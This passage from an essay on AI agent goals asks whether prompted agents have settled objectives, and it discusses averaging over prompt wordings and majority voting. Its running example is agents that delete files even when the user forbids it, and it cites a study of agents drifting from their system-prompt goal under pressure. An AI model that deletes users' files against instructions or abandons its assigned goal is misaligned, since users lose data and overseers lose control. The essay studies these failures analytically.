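### A different objective, or none?

An agent that deletes files in half of its runs might have different objectives in different runs, or no settled objective at all. The overall rate can't distinguish these possibilities, but behaviour within a run can. If each run contains ten separate decisions about whether to delete something, an agent that settles on an objective early and keeps to it should delete every time or never. An agent that decides each case as if by tossing a coin would be that consistent in only about one run in 500.

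The tester can also ask the agent at the end of the run what it was trying to do. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) did this with agents given one goal in the system prompt, such as minimising the emissions of an investment portfolio, and then pressured to pursue a competing one, such as maximising profit. Some runs exceeded 140,000 tokens. A language model sorted the agents' statements by the goal they named, and the paper reports that these statements generally matched what the agents had done. This suggests that asking is a useful and easy check, though the phrasing of the question could affect the reply.

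If an agent has no settled objective, step 3 of the argument from sensitivity fails, because rewording has not replaced one objective with another. Step 4 still holds, because the prompt has not settled an objective. This is worse for the appeal to prompted agents than a change of goal would be, because an agent with no goal is not an example of any combination of intelligence and goal. An agent that switches goals with the layout of its prompt is at least an example of one system with several goals. Bostrom allows that for an agent to have certain motivations, they may need to be "functionally integrated" with the way it makes decisions. An instruction that guides an agent's choices when it is written as a paragraph but not as a list hardly meets that condition.

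### Averaging over phrasings

A defender of promptable goals might answer that any single wording is a noisy measurement, and that averaging over many wordings would reveal a stable goal. Part of this has good statistical support. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate sources of error in test scores. It treats prompt wordings as random draws from a larger set, so the error they cause shrinks as researchers average over more of them. If the wordings are independent, averaging over ten cuts the variance due to wording to a tenth.

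The method requires all of the wordings to measure the same thing, which rules out some of the looser paraphrases in published experiments. Averaging also removes only what varies between the wordings. According to the paper, the effects of the model, the temperature and the scoring method do not shrink when researchers add wordings within a single design. The same should apply to any feature that the wordings share, so if every version of an instruction is in the system prompt, averaging cannot show what the agent would do if the instruction were in the user's message.

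Even a precise average over layouts may not describe how an agent behaves under any one prompt. Agent B's average deletion rate is 60% when the user asks for deletion and 40% when the user forbids it. This is a real and stable effect of content, but a user who forbids deletion in a prompt written as a paragraph still loses files 70% of the time. The content claim is about what happens under each prompt, and the average only describes the model's overall tendencies.

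Developers could, however, build the averaging into the agent. Before each deletion, a program could send the request to Agent B's model 25 times, choosing a layout at random each time, and follow the majority. The combined system would then delete about 85% of the time when the user wanted deletion and 15% of the time when the user did not. Content would have far more influence over this system than over a single run of the model, so the approximate version of the content claim could be nearly true of the system but false of the model inside it. Voting would not correct an error that all the layouts shared, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps would need thousands of extra calls to the model.
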